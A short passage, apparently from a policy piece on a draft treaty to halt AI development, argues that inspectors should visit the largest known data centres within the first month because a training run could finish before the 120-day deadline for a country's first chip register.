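Inspectors also need to arrive early. If a country began the example run on the day it signed, it would finish in 100 days, but the draft treaty gives it 120 days to submit its first chip register. A government negotiating a halt should therefore ask for inspectors to visit the largest known data centres within the first month, while the slower work of tracing smaller groups of chips continues.
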